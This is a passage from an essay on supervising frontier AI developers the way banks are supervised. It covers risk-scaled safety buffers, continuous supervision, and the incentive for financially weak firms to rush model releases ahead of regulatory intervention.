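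Its "safety buffers" contain no money that could absorb a loss. A developer with a riskier system would have to spend more on safety, allow more time and undergo more independent audits. It might also have to isolate the system from networks or limit the tools it can use. Three measures determine the size of the buffer: how much damage the system could do, how thoroughly experts have tested it, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The first is

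computing power used in training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, and multiplying the three gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed too little, the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for both factors, 0.85 and 0.25. This about doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest category.

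Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as only 588 because most of the testers work for the developer or have limited access. The strictest category requires 1,000 counted hours. The contracted outside testers in the example could make up the difference in about 840 more hours, which would cost $420,000 at $500 an hour. The model also has to stop sending code to other systems until an independent audit is complete, and for a developer short of cash, that delay could cost far more than the tests.

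None of the three measures includes the developer's cash, debts or chance of failure, so Mehta's buffers would be the same for a rich developer and one with a month of cash if their models and testing were the same. The rule does reward care, because thorough independent testing reduces the buffer. Mehta also adapts the "living will", a bank's plan for its own orderly closure, but his version covers shutting down a dangerous model rather than winding up a bankrupt company.

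In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision that relies more on judgement than on formulas. A law would forbid developers from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and attend meetings. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

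Wills does not discuss solvency either, but the supervisors he describes would be well placed to notice financial trouble. They could see a plan to cut the testing budget before an accident happened or the company missed a payment. Bennett builds on this work in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, arguing that regulators need to watch AI companies continuously because periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough.

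Supervisors could combine the two approaches, using a developer's finances to decide how closely to watch it and the danger of its models to decide what to stop. A weak company with a harmless product could then take commercial risks freely. Wills warns, however, that developers can pay much more than governments, which makes it hard for supervisors to hire experts and may make them too friendly to the industry.

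### Gambling before the regulator arrives

A developer that expects intervention may gamble to avoid it. Suppose the weak firm, with its original stake of 200, will soon fall into a zone whose restrictions would cost its owners 30. If it is careful, they will have 170. If it rushes out a model and succeeds, the new revenue will keep it out of the zone and they will have 210. The expected value of rushing is 0.95 × 210, or 199.5, so they rush. For firms this close to the zone, the stake below which owners do better by rushing rises from 190 to 790.

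A check that stops half of hasty releases would halve the accidents, but a blocked release would now have to cost the firm 29.5 instead of 1 to make the firm careful. The same problem appears in banking theory, where Levonian (1991) and Davies and McManus (1991), both cited by Aggarwal and Jacques, showed that early closure can encourage banks to hold riskier assets. A regulator can reduce the incentive to take risks by introducing restrictions in small steps and by applying strong release checks to every developer, financially healthy or not.

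Intervention can also hasten the failure it is meant to manage. Suppose a developer will be worth 400 if it finds new funding and nothing otherwise. With a 60 per cent chance of funding, its owners' stake is worth 240. If investors learn that the regulator has restricted the company and the chance falls to 40 per cent, the stake drops to 160, and rushing becomes attractive to the owners because they have less to lose. Confidential supervision would help, although a listed company might have to tell its shareholders about the restrictions.

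Supervisors may also wait too long, because closing a company causes immediate losses that people can blame on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had been worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. American law tries to counter such delay by setting deadlines and requiring a public report on the supervisors' conduct whenever a bank failure causes the deposit insurer a large loss.

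Deadlines will not work if everyone expects the government to ignore them. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI's ambitions with those of the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because it considered the company indispensable. If the owners of a leading developer expect a similar rescue, the threat of closure will not make them careful. Small start-ups have no such protection, so early intervention would probably be most credible against the developers that are easiest to replace.
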